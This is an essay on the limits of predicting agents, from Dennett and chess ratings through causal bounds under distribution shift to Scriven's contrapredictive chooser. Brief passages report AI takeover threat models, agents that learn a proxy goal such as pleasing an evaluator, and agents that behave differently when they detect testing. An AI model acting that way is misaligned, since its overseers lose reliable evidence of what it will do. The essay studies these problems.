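Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. A forecaster who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of nature to what the thing is made of. One who takes the *design stance* assumes that it works as its maker intended, so he expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time without opening it up. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. This often works for a chess computer, even though he could never trace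 its circuits fast enough to predict its next move.

Dennett admitted that the intentional stance rarely predicts an exact action. It can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or what words a politician will use, although we may be confident that the trader will avoid a certain kind of share today or that the politician will side with the unions. In a chess game, it may rule out most of the legal moves but leave several plausible ones. Dennett thought ignoring the details was partly an advantage, because it lets us make predictions that build on one another. If Ruth accepts the publisher's offer, her friends can predict that she will be at its office on her first morning. They don't need to know whether she will cycle or take the bus, a choice she may be almost indifferent about.

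In two essays from 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered how to predict an agent who is better at the task than the forecaster. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If he could, he would play as well as Kasparov by making the moves he predicted Kasparov would make in his place. But according to Yudkowsky, if the weak player believes Kasparov is better, he expects the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won.

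The rating system that chess federations use makes the point precise. A player rated *D* points above her opponent should on average score this share of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point:

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

That is 91% when *D* is 400 and 99% when it is 800. The formula doesn't use any information about moves. If a player makes 40 moves in a game and has about 30 legal options each time, specifying all her moves would take roughly 196 bits. Specifying whether she wins, draws or loses takes at most 1.6 bits, but for most purposes the result is what people want to know.

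Near ties between moves barely affect a forecast of who will win. Suppose one move gives the champion a 90.1% chance of winning and another 90.0%. An onlooker can't tell which she will play, but should expect her to win about 90% of the time either way. She also adapts to her opponent's moves, so many different games lead to the same result. In Meehl's terms, the causality is divergent for the individual moves but convergent for the result.

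Yudkowsky distinguished this kind of unpredictability from randomness. Suppose the weak player writes down a probability for each move Kasparov might make, and a machine then plays in Kasparov's place by picking moves at random with those probabilities. The weak player might be equally unsure of the next move in both games, but he should expect the machine to play much worse. When Kasparov surprises him, Kasparov has usually seen something he missed.

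Yudkowsky later called this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write realistically about characters far more intelligent than himself. The more intelligent we think an agent is, the less confident we are about its exact actions and the more confident we are about their outcome. An exception is when the best action is obvious. If only one legal move saves Kasparov from checkmate, a beginner who sees this can predict that he will play it. In noughts and crosses, which an ordinary adult can learn to play perfectly, extra intelligence makes no difference.

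The same problem arises for a program that designs a more capable successor. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out that the program can't check every action its successor will take, because it would already have to be as capable as the successor to do so. It has to rely on general reasons for expecting the successor's actions to be good.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

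The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the chess argument into a general claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). He argued that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter agent will do to reach its goals, even if they know what those goals are. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
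2. She could then make the same decisions herself.
3. She would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is.

Step 2 is sound only if she makes her predictions in time to use them. A player who needed a year to work out each of Kasparov's moves could predict them all without being able to beat him in a tournament. Step 3 assumes that the predictions come from her own reasoning. If she runs an exact copy of the system in the same situation, she may learn what it will do without understanding why. She and the copy together are then as capable as the system, which doesn't contradict step 4. The argument does show that a method able to predict all the decisions must draw on at least as much ability as the decisions require, wherever that ability comes from.

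Yampolskiy's limit applies to predicting every decision a smarter agent makes. Some decisions can still be predicted. For example, a child can predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy also accepted that forecasters could do better than chance. His limit comes from the forecaster's lack of ability, so it would remain even if the smarter agent always strongly preferred its best option. Near ties between options impose a different limit, because they can make a choice unpredictable even to a forecaster who is far more intelligent than the person choosing.

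In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions about the future from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, but nobody can predict where each of its molecules will be an hour later. They say it has often been easier to predict that people would eventually build something the laws of physics allow, such as a flying machine, than to predict when. They think it is similarly hard to predict when anyone will build a superintelligence or how it would defeat humanity, but easy to predict that it would win such a conflict, much as we can predict that a strong chess program will beat us.

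### When goals are a poor guide

In chess, the rules define the goal, and players nearly always want to win. But a grandmaster playing her six-year-old son may prefer to lose, and an onlooker who assumes she wants to win will confidently predict the wrong result. Her skill makes his mistake worse, because she can arrange a defeat that a weaker player might spoil by accident. Outside games, goals are often vague or unknown. "Ruth wants a good life" is true but doesn't rule out any job she might plausibly take. Her friends can't predict her choice from a goal they inferred from that same choice, so they need other evidence of the goal, such as her earlier decisions.

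Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this difficulty by arguing that they don't need to know a superintelligence's exact goal, because whatever it wanted, more energy and raw materials would probably help, and people would be in the way. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, since it doesn't specify the goal. But it applies only to agents that have goals large or open-ended enough to make more resources worth pursuing and that don't also care what happens to people. Chess gives us a reason to expect a much more capable opponent to beat us, but whether an AI system will be our opponent depends on what goals its training produces.

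Predicting what an agent will do from its goal also requires the agent to pursue that goal consistently. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent does each one correctly 99% of the time. If it can't recover from mistakes, its chance of finishing successfully is about 37%. If it corrects nine tenths of its mistakes, the chance rises to about 90%. An agent can therefore be very competent at each step but unpredictable over the whole task, so a forecaster needs to know both its goal and how well it corrects mistakes. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI agents fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by making scattered errors.

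Outcomes can be as hard to predict as actions. When two players have equal ratings, the chess formula predicts that each will score half the points on average, and knowing that both want to win doesn't help. Whether the outcome or the actions are easier to predict depends on how unequal the players are and how tightly the rules limit what they can do. We can predict that Kasparov will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves, whereas in Hayek's ball game, where the players are evenly matched, we can predict only the kinds of action and not the winner.

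Results can also tie when they satisfy the same goal equally well. A forecaster who knew only the goal of the agent clearing disk space could confidently predict that the owner would have more space, but not that the photographs would still be there.

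## What past behaviour reveals about an agent in a new setting

The owner of the photographs might trust the agent because he has watched it clear disk space a hundred times, and each time it deleted old log files. If the log files were always the largest folder, this record fits both an agent that deletes whatever its owner will miss least and an agent that deletes the largest folder. The two agents will behave differently on the first disk where the photographs take up more space than the logs.

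A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which someone has observed an agent and those in which it will act. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an observer can predict across such a shift. They assumed that the observer has unlimited data from the first setting and knows what the agent is trying to maximise. The observer lacks only the agent's *world model*, its internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes, and as a result often can't rule out any action in the new setting.

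### Grounding and the preference gap

The agent in the paper takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its world model. Utility is a number between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if she doesn't. For each choice, the observer sees the circumstances, the action and the result.

Bellot and colleagues describe both the world and the agent's picture of it as *structural causal models*, which list variables and give a rule for working out each one from the others and from hidden factors. An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone, to show what would happen if somebody forced the variable to take that value. The results can differ from what we see when the variable takes the same value by itself. For example, it often rains on days when people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't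 make it rain.

An agent is *grounded* in a setting if its beliefs about the effects of its actions there are correct. In symbols, for every action *d*,

P̂<sub>d</sub>(V) = P<sub>d</sub>(V)

where V stands for all the variables, P<sub>d</sub> for their true probabilities when the agent takes action *d*, and P̂<sub>d</sub> for the probabilities in its world model. Long training by trial and error might bring an agent close to this. The observer can then predict it in the setting where it trained, because he can work out which action does best there and the agent knows this too. But the agent can be right about all of this and still be wrong about what would happen under an intervention that it has never seen.

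The *preference gap*, written Δ, is the expected utility of action *d* minus that of action *d*\*, according to the agent's world model of the new setting. If these are the only two actions, the size of the gap is the agent's margin. The observer can't measure the gap, but he can calculate its lowest and highest values across all the world models that fit his data. If the lowest value is positive, the agent won't take *d*\*.

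An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one action, which allows a range prediction. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one, which allows a point prediction. Weak predictability may be enough for a safety engineer if they can rule out the dangerous action.

### Two world models that fit the same record

In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for patients with a certain disease. Whether they recover also depends on their blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on hidden factors such as fitness. The hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types:

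| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

The observer sees only how often each combination of blood pressure and result follows each treatment, not anyone's type. Treatment 1 works for three fifths of patients and treatment 0 for two fifths, so a grounded agent prefers treatment 1.

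Now a hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4. But nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 with a blood pressure of 1, so the record doesn't determine what the agent believes about them. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the record exactly. In the table below, 1 means the patient recovers when her blood pressure is fixed at 1.

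| Type | First model, treatment 0 | First model, treatment 1 | Second model, treatment 0 | Second model, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

An agent with the first world model will give treatment 1, and an agent with the second will give treatment 0. More data from ordinary patients wouldn't help the observer tell them apart.

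He can still calculate limits on each treatment's expected utility. Treatment 1 works for types 1 and 4, so its expected utility is at least 0.4, and it would be 1 if the treatment also worked for the three unseen types. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so its expected utility is between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since it could be positive or negative, he can't rule out either treatment.

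The first agent prefers treatment 1 by 0.6 and the second prefers treatment 0 by 0.4, so neither is close to indifferent. The choice is still a near tie for this observer because his uncertainty about the margin is larger than the margin. Ruth's friends could have predicted her choice by measuring her values more precisely, but this observer has already measured everything in the first setting perfectly and needs evidence from a different one.

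### How common the new condition was

Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies when somebody fixes one or more variables at a known value *z*, as the second drug does. The observer can rule out action *d*\* if and only if there is another action *d* whose lowest possible expected utility is higher than the highest possible expected utility of *d*\*. Suppose the agent sees circumstances *c* before it chooses. For each action, let *p* be the probability that *z* occurs by itself, *q* the probability that *z* and *c* occur together, and *v* the average utility when they do. The condition is then

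*v*<sub>d</sub>*q*<sub>d</sub> / (*q*<sub>d</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>d</sub>) > (*v*<sub>d\*</sub>*q*<sub>d\*</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>d\*</sub>) / (*q*<sub>d\*</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>d\*</sub>)

This becomes much simpler if the agent sees nothing before choosing and *z* is equally common whichever action it takes. The observer can then rule out *d*\* when

*v*<sub>d</sub> − *v*<sub>d\*</sub> > (1 − *p*) / *p*

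The left side measures how much better *d* did than *d*\* in the cases where the new condition already held. The table shows how large this advantage must be.

| How often the condition occurred in training | Advantage needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 (impossible) |
| 50% | more than 1 (impossible) |
| 67% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Utility runs from 0 to 1, so no advantage can exceed 1. If the condition held in half of the training cases or fewer, the observer can't rule out any action, however well another did. In the medical example, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. Their recovery rate was 100% with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0, an advantage of 0.5. That advantage would have been enough to rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had had that blood pressure.

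The limits are narrower when the conditions are common, because there are fewer cases about which the agent could believe anything. In the simple version, the interval for the gap is 2(1 − *p*) wide, which is 1.2 in the example and would be 0.2 if *p* were 90%. To show that nobody can improve on these limits, Bellot and colleagues construct a world model in which every unseen case turns out as badly as possible under *d* and as well as possible under *d*\*. This model may be far-fetched, but it is consistent with the record.

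Predictions about particular circumstances are harder. Suppose 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, and a tenth of those have a fast pulse, which the agent can see. For fast-pulse patients, the advantage needed is 0.1/0.09, or about 1.1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The second drug might also change patients' pulses, so most of the fast-pulse patients in the new setting could come from the 10% not observed to have that blood pressure.

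### Other settings and unspecified changes

An observer can narrow the limits by watching the agent in more than one setting. Suppose the new drug will fix both blood pressure and pulse, and only 49% of ordinary patients have the required combination, which is too few to rule anything out. If the agent has also worked at a clinic where every patient's blood pressure is already fixed and 70% have the required pulse, an advantage of 0.43 is enough to rule something out.

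Theorem 2 covers such cases, as long as the agent is grounded in every setting the observer uses. The observer can take the lowest value for one action from one setting and the highest value for the other action from another, choosing the pair that gives the most informative limit. Adding a setting never widens the limits. Engineers who want to predict an agent should test it under conditions that resemble the new setting, because more tests under the old conditions add nothing once the agent's behaviour there is well known.

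Sometimes the agent learns that something has changed but not how. For example, a hospital might tell it only that the new patients differ from earlier ones in blood pressure. By Theorem 3, the observer then can't rule out any action, whatever data he has, because the agent might take the news to mean that every patient's blood pressure will be the opposite of what it would have been before. In that case, nobody would have seen any patient in the condition that matters, and the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

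A little information about the change helps. In another version of the example, the agent moves to an older population, and both it and the observer know that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1. By Theorem 4, the gap for those patients is between −0.55 and 1. This range is wider than the one for a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1, because the observer doesn't know which patients make up the other 10%. The limits in Theorem 4 may also be wider than necessary, so an observer who can't use them to rule out an action might be able to rule it out another way.

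### Agents that fall short of the assumptions

Real agents will rarely have exactly correct beliefs or exactly the intended goal, so Bellot and colleagues recalculate the limits under weaker assumptions. The table gives the gap in favour of treatment 1 when a drug fixes blood pressure at 1.

| Assumption | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent with the intended goal | −0.40 | 0.80 |
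| Approximately grounded agent | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| Grounded agent with a proxy goal | −0.64 | 0.82 |

In the second row, the agent's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Bellot and colleagues found these limits by sampling distributions at random, which can miss the most extreme ones. An error of 0.1 could lower the minimum for treatment 1 from 0.4 to 0.3 and raise the maximum for treatment 0 from 0.8 to 0.9. The exact lower limit is therefore 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and the same reasoning gives an exact upper limit of 0.9.

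In the third row, the agent pursues its own idea of health instead of the laboratory measure its designers chose. The observer knows only that when the measure shows a patient is healthy, the agent agrees at least 90% of the time. The observer doesn't know how the agent judges patients the measure shows as ill. So even if the agent agreed about every patient the measure shows as healthy, the gap could be as low as −0.6, not −0.4. If the observer knew of no connection between the two goals, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

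An agent might also ignore small differences in utility. If it reliably avoids an action only when another is better by more than some amount λ, an observer can rule that action out only if the lowest gap exceeds λ, not just zero. Such near ties add a source of uncertainty besides the agent's world model, and the observer needs to know λ to allow for them.

Other assumptions narrow the limits. The two world models in the example differ because the hidden factors affect both blood pressure and recovery, so patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1 may respond differently from those who get it from a drug. If the observer and the agent both knew that no hidden factor affected both, the patients already seen would be a fair guide to the rest. Treatment 1 would then be worth 1 and treatment 0 would be worth 0.5, so the observer could predict that the agent would choose treatment 1. Bellot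 and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption, applied only among patients who share some recorded characteristic, also narrows the limits.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The observer may also want to know whether the agent believes that its actions are fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to a woman if it would have served her equally well had she been a man. The agent's belief about this is about a situation that never occurs. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can narrow down the difference the agent expects between the two cases only to an interval of width 1, which always includes zero. The observer therefore can't conclude from behaviour alone that an agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

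Behaviour reveals more about harm, which they define as the share of people who would have done better under some standard action. But the formula in their Theorem 6 can't be right as it stands. A treatment that cures everybody harms nobody, yet the formula gives it a harm at least as large as the standard treatment's cure rate. If the standard treatment cures a share *v*<sub>0</sub> and the new one a share *v*<sub>1</sub>, the harm is at least the larger of 0 and *v*<sub>0</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>, and at most the smaller of *v*<sub>0</sub> and 1 − *v*<sub>1</sub>. For ordinary patients in the medical example, a grounded agent could therefore believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of them.

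### How far the result reaches

The formulas depend on what follows each action, not on how often the agent chose it, so an observer could calculate the same limits from a clinical trial in which the agent took no part. Calling this a limit on predicting agents "from behaviour" is therefore slightly misleading. The agent's own behaviour matters mainly as evidence that it is competent enough to be grounded. The agent must also have tried every action at least occasionally, or its record won't show what those actions do.

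The assumption that agents have world models has some support. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. This is consistent with the medical example, because a policy covers what the agent would do in pursuit of many different goals, which is far more than the observer learns from watching it pursue one.

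Very capable agents may in some ways be easier to predict. On their conference poster, Bellot and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. If the hospital knew that the medical system adapted this well, it could run a trial on patients taking the second drug and predict that the system would choose whichever treatment worked better. The two world models in the example make prediction hard because the observer knows only that the agent is competent with ordinary patients.

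The limits also don't give the probability of each action. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, for each unseen type and each treatment, the agent is equally likely to expect recovery or failure, independently of the rest. The chance is then 66% that the agent prefers treatment 1, 11% that it prefers treatment 0 and 23% that the two tie. These figures are useful only if his assumption is reasonable, and he can't check that from the record. Bellot and colleagues' limits hold without any such assumption, which makes them better suited to guarantees than to everyday forecasts.

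They acknowledge several other restrictions. Their causal models contain no feedback loops, although an agent's actions often change the conditions it later faces. They assume unlimited data, so an observer with a few hundred records should also allow for sampling error. They leave out agents that follow fixed rules regardless of expected utility. They also leave out what agents say about their plans, since an agent's statements may not match its actions.

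### When the goal is unknown too

Most observers of an AI agent don't know exactly what goal it has learned. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that a delivery drone can be dangerous because of its goal or because of its beliefs. A drone with a harmless goal and a faulty map might set a pizza down on a motorway. Somebody who saw this happen couldn't tell whether the goal or the map was at fault, so they wouldn't know whether correcting the map would solve the problem.

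*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer an agent's goal from its actions. They all need assumptions beyond the record of what the agent did. For example, a goal that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because every action is then tied for best.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Everitt and Richens, shows how two sensible goals can also fit the same training. Suppose developers use an engineer's judgements to train an agent to say whether computer code is correct, and the engineer is right about every training example. The agent might learn to report whether code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. Either goal would produce perfect scores in training, but the two lead to different answers when the code contains a mistake too subtle for the engineer to notice.

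Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals lead to the same actions throughout training but sharply different ones elsewhere, a training method that favours neither may produce an agent with the wrong goal. Real training methods may favour some goals over others, perhaps because they are simpler, so the result may not apply to them. The proof also doesn't establish how often training will produce the wrong goal.

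They also say that Bellot and colleagues' treatment of proxy goals covers only goals that remain correlated with the intended one after a shift. Bellot and colleagues say they don't need to know how the goals are related in the new setting. They are right in the medical example, because the limits use only the agreement seen in training and allow for any belief about the unseen patients. But this doesn't help much with the subtle mistakes in the code. If training never included such a mistake, *p* is zero, and Theorem 1 doesn't rule out any answer either.

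Experiments confirm that goals are hard to infer, even in the setting where the observer learned to infer them. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four methods for guessing where an agent is heading from its path so far. The best method named the right goal 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 56% after all of it. It did about as well with agents it had never seen, at 12%, 36% and 57%. Only the figures for partial paths apply to a forecast made before the agent finishes.

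*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested whether neural networks could identify the motivations and belief systems of simulated agents from their actions alone. One family of networks levelled off at 24% accuracy on belief systems. A network with three times as many adjustable parameters as another did worse, which suggests that size wasn't the problem. The networks tended to default to "True Neutral" for agents whose behaviour was ambiguous. A better method might do better, whereas Bellot and colleagues' limits apply to every method that uses the same data and assumptions.

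Some methods no longer assume that the agent acts perfectly. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns a separate model of behaviour for each possible goal from examples that may include mistakes and habitual biases. It then checks which model best fits a new agent's actions so far. If people pursuing a certain goal usually take a detour, a detour becomes evidence for that goal. The method needs a list of possible goals and examples of agents pursuing each one, so it can't identify a goal that isn't on the list.

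*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behaviour with evidence from inside the agent, so researchers can judge its actions against its beliefs as well as the facts. An agent that walks into a dead end may be pursuing its goal well if its internal map shows a way through, even though its behaviour alone would make it look aimless.

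Inferring goals from behaviour also requires that the agent would have acted the same way if nobody had been collecting data. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), this assumption fails when an agent can tell that it is being evaluated and adjusts its behaviour. The observer then has data only from tests and none from the situation he wants to predict, in which the agent is not being evaluated.

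## Agents that respond to being predicted or tested

People, too, may behave differently when they realise that somebody is predicting what they will do. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover his car. She doesn't tell him that she expects him to crash, but he works it out from her refusal, drives more carefully and has no accident.

Scriven thought that some people could defeat a forecast even without a hint like this one. He argued that nobody with the same information as such a person could correctly forecast their choice, even in secret.

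### Scriven's theorem

The theorem concerns a predictor and a chooser. The predictor is rational and has some information about the chooser, including any laws or skills that he uses to turn facts into forecasts. The chooser meets three conditions:

- She is rational, and she must take one of two or more options, any of which she could take.
- She is contrapredictive, so she wants to falsify any prediction of her choice.
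- She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose Ruth meets these conditions and one of her friends is the predictor. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose her friend's information implies that she will join the publisher, and that she will in fact do so.
2. Her friend is rational, so he predicts that she will join the publisher.
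3. Ruth has the same information and enough time, so she works out that he predicts this.
4. She wants to prove him wrong, so she takes another job.
5. She therefore doesn't join the publisher, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning applies to the other four offers. Either her friend's information doesn't imply that she will take any particular job, or some of it is false and implies that she will take one she doesn't take.

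Unlike the argument about near ties, this proof doesn't depend on measurement error. It holds even if her friend knows her values, memories and mood exactly. Learning more about her wouldn't help him if she knew that he had learned it.

Both arguments depend on how much Ruth wants to surprise her friend. Scriven requires surprise to be worth more to her than the difference between her most and least valued options. The proof requires it to be worth more only than the margin between her first and second choices, which for Ruth is 1 point. If her friend names any job but her favourite, she can surprise him by taking her favourite. If he names her favourite, she has to take her second choice and lose that point. A remark that slightly annoys her could be enough to make her do so. Suppes (1985), in *Explaining the Unpredictable*, describes nearly matched feelings as a source of drama when people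 choose colleges, careers and spouses, and a small wish to surprise could change those choices too.

A critic might object that Ruth couldn't do the opposite of what was predicted if the predictor really knew everything about her. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Somebody announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. A predictor who knew everything would also have had to say left or right, so the guess has an even chance of matching that predictor's answer. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is about one in a thousand. Scriven admitted that the feat is fairly trivial, since a person only has to respond to "left" by turning right.

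### Whether both sides can finish

Suppes gave the first reply to Scriven's chapter at a philosophy meeting in May 1963, before the chapter was in print, and published it as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Later writers cite this paper for the point that everything in such an example can be fully determined, so nothing in it is essentially unpredictable.

Scriven could accept that everything is determined. He held that something causes Ruth's choice and that we could find the cause afterwards, so we may be able to explain a choice we couldn't predict. He also conceded that somebody with information she didn't know about might predict her. He compared his result with the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain mathematical systems always contain a formula they can't prove. A stronger system may prove that formula, but it will contain another that it can't.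 Similarly, a new fact about Ruth may let her friend predict her once, but it stops helping when she learns that he has it.

Lewis and Richardson gave a more damaging reply in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), where they identified a hidden premise. The friend's failure is interesting only if he has enough time and computing power to finish his prediction, and Ruth must have enough to finish repeating it. Scriven assumed that both could finish, but how much each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

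Suppose her friend has to follow every step of Ruth's reasoning and then take one more, and Ruth has to follow every step of his and then take one more. If he has time for *p* steps and she has time for *c*, they both finish only when

*p* ≥ *c* + 1 and *c* ≥ *p* + 1

No numbers satisfy both conditions. If he has time for more steps than she does, he finishes and she can't discover his prediction in time to defeat it. If she has time for more, he is still calculating when she chooses, so he can only guess. Shortcuts could let both finish. For example, if each needed 10 steps plus half as many as the other took, both could finish in 20. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that some such pair of numbers exists the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and compare it to assuming that two rival countries can find levels of armament that satisfy them both.

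Scriven might reply that Ruth could take as long as she needed. Lewis and Richardson answer that her friend could then do the same. Either both would eventually finish, which would make the premise true after all, or both would calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle.

Their objection refutes the claim that there could be a chooser whom no predictor could ever predict. They grant the weaker claim that for any given predictor, there could be a chooser whom that predictor can't predict. This still limits forecasters, because their computing power is finite and they can't control how much the people they study will have.

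### Devices that reverse a prediction

Ruth doesn't have to calculate anything if her friend tells her his prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, reduces this case to a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, and the box lights the other one. An engineer could easily build a deterministic version. Yet in a deterministic universe, Laplace's intelligence ought to be able to predict which light will come on.

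Imprecise measurement doesn't explain why the computer can't predict which light the box will turn on. Dorst points out that an engineer could design the box to turn on its green light whenever a lever is within a certain range, so small errors in measuring the lever's position don't matter. A faster computer doesn't help either, because the box acts after it receives the prediction.

Ismael's explanation has two parts. First, nobody inside the universe can know its total state. In Newton's physics, a forecaster could list any number of past events, but something not on the list could still interfere, so he would also have to know that the list was complete. In Einstein's physics, nothing travels faster than light, so someone who makes a forecast at noon can't know about a flash of radiation that starts at noon and will reach him at half past twelve.

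Second, the prediction helps cause what the box does. To predict the light, the forecaster has to predict his own prediction, and he must change it as soon as he does. He has no difficulty if somebody else enters the prediction and he keeps his own to himself. When he sees the other person enter "red", he knows that the green light will come on.

The second part explains more than the first. Distant radiation does not affect a well-shielded box, and a forecaster could know everything that affects the box except the word he is about to enter.

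Syrakos (2023) argues in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. In his version, the forecaster announces his prediction by pressing a red or a green button, and each button turns on the light of the other colour. Pressing the green button is therefore a way of turning on the red light. If everybody agreed that each button stood for the light it turns on, the same box would make every prediction come true. Changing what the buttons mean wouldn't make predictions about Ruth come true, because she responds to what her friend means.

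Syrakos is right that the puzzle doesn't count against determinism. But many forecasters have to publish their forecasts, or act on them, where the people concerned can see. Ismael mentions election forecasts, which affect who votes, and the stock market, where people trade on one another's predictions.

A prediction can also make itself true. If someone asks a computer what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael regards decisions as predictions of this kind. Ruth can't be wrong about which job she is deciding to take, so she can settle the question by making a decision, even though her friends can't answer it by measurement.

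### Forecasts that people have seen

A published forecast can be right if the forecaster allows for its effect. Scriven discusses a result by the social scientist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can sometimes announce exactly what share of a group will act in a certain way. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast puts him above 50%. If the pollster announces *x*%, the candidate gets

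52 − 0.5(*x* − 50)

This equals *x* when *x* is about 51.3, so the pollster should announce 51.3%.

The method requires voters to respond gradually. Scriven's counterexample is a group of supporters who all switch as soon as a forecast shows their candidate winning. Suppose the candidate gets 52% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or less, and 46% if it is higher. The pollster then cannot announce a correct forecast, because any figure up to 50% will be too low and any higher figure will be too high.

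Scriven thought one person could also defeat forecasts of how often she will do something. If a forecaster says that she will choose from the first half of a list *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. However, this rule fails for a forecast of 50%, which comes true. To defeat every forecast, she would have to change her behaviour abruptly at some forecast value, for example by always choosing from the first half when the forecast is 50% or less and never when it is higher.

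### The comparison with Turing's halting problem

According to Dorst, the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that a similarity to Alan Turing's work on halting helps to explain the puzzle of the box. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts, running for ever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

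D contains a copy of H, so it can work out H's answer without being told, much as Ruth does by repeating her friend's calculation. If a programmer replaced H with a real program that never gave a wrong answer, that program would never give any answer about D. Lewis and Richardson describe a similar outcome when the predictor can't finish.

Ismael rejects a related argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people can't predict their own decisions. She points out that a person who had solved the halting problem could still look at a prediction of their own decision and do something else. Syrakos also thinks the comparison with the halting problem doesn't explain the puzzle. They seem right about the box, because it lights up at once and there is no question of whether it will finish. The comparison fits Scriven's original theorem better, because there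 each side's calculation depends on the other's.

### Keeping a prediction hidden

These replies leave a narrower limit than the one Scriven claimed. No predictor can guarantee that it will show a correct point prediction to every agent it predicts, because some agents may be contrapredictive. The limit doesn't affect predictors who keep their forecasts, or the information behind them, from the agent.

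Predictors find it harder to stay hidden when they use their forecasts, as the insurance agent did. Scriven advised a predictor with secret information about an opponent to save it until he could make a very large gain, because once he uses it, the opponent may realise what he knows and change her behaviour.

A contrapredictive chooser can also misjudge the predictor. Suppose Ruth's friend knows little about her and predicts that she will take the hospital job because it pays more. She thinks he knows how much she wants to work near home, so she expects him to predict that she will choose the publisher. She takes the hospital job to surprise him, and his prediction comes true.

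### How opposition creates ties

Someone who doesn't know what a predictor knows can make herself harder to predict by choosing at random. If she picks each of *n* options with equal probability, a predictor will be right only one time in *n* on average. Lewis and Richardson distinguish this method from Scriven's theorem because it makes her only as unpredictable as the coin or other device she uses.

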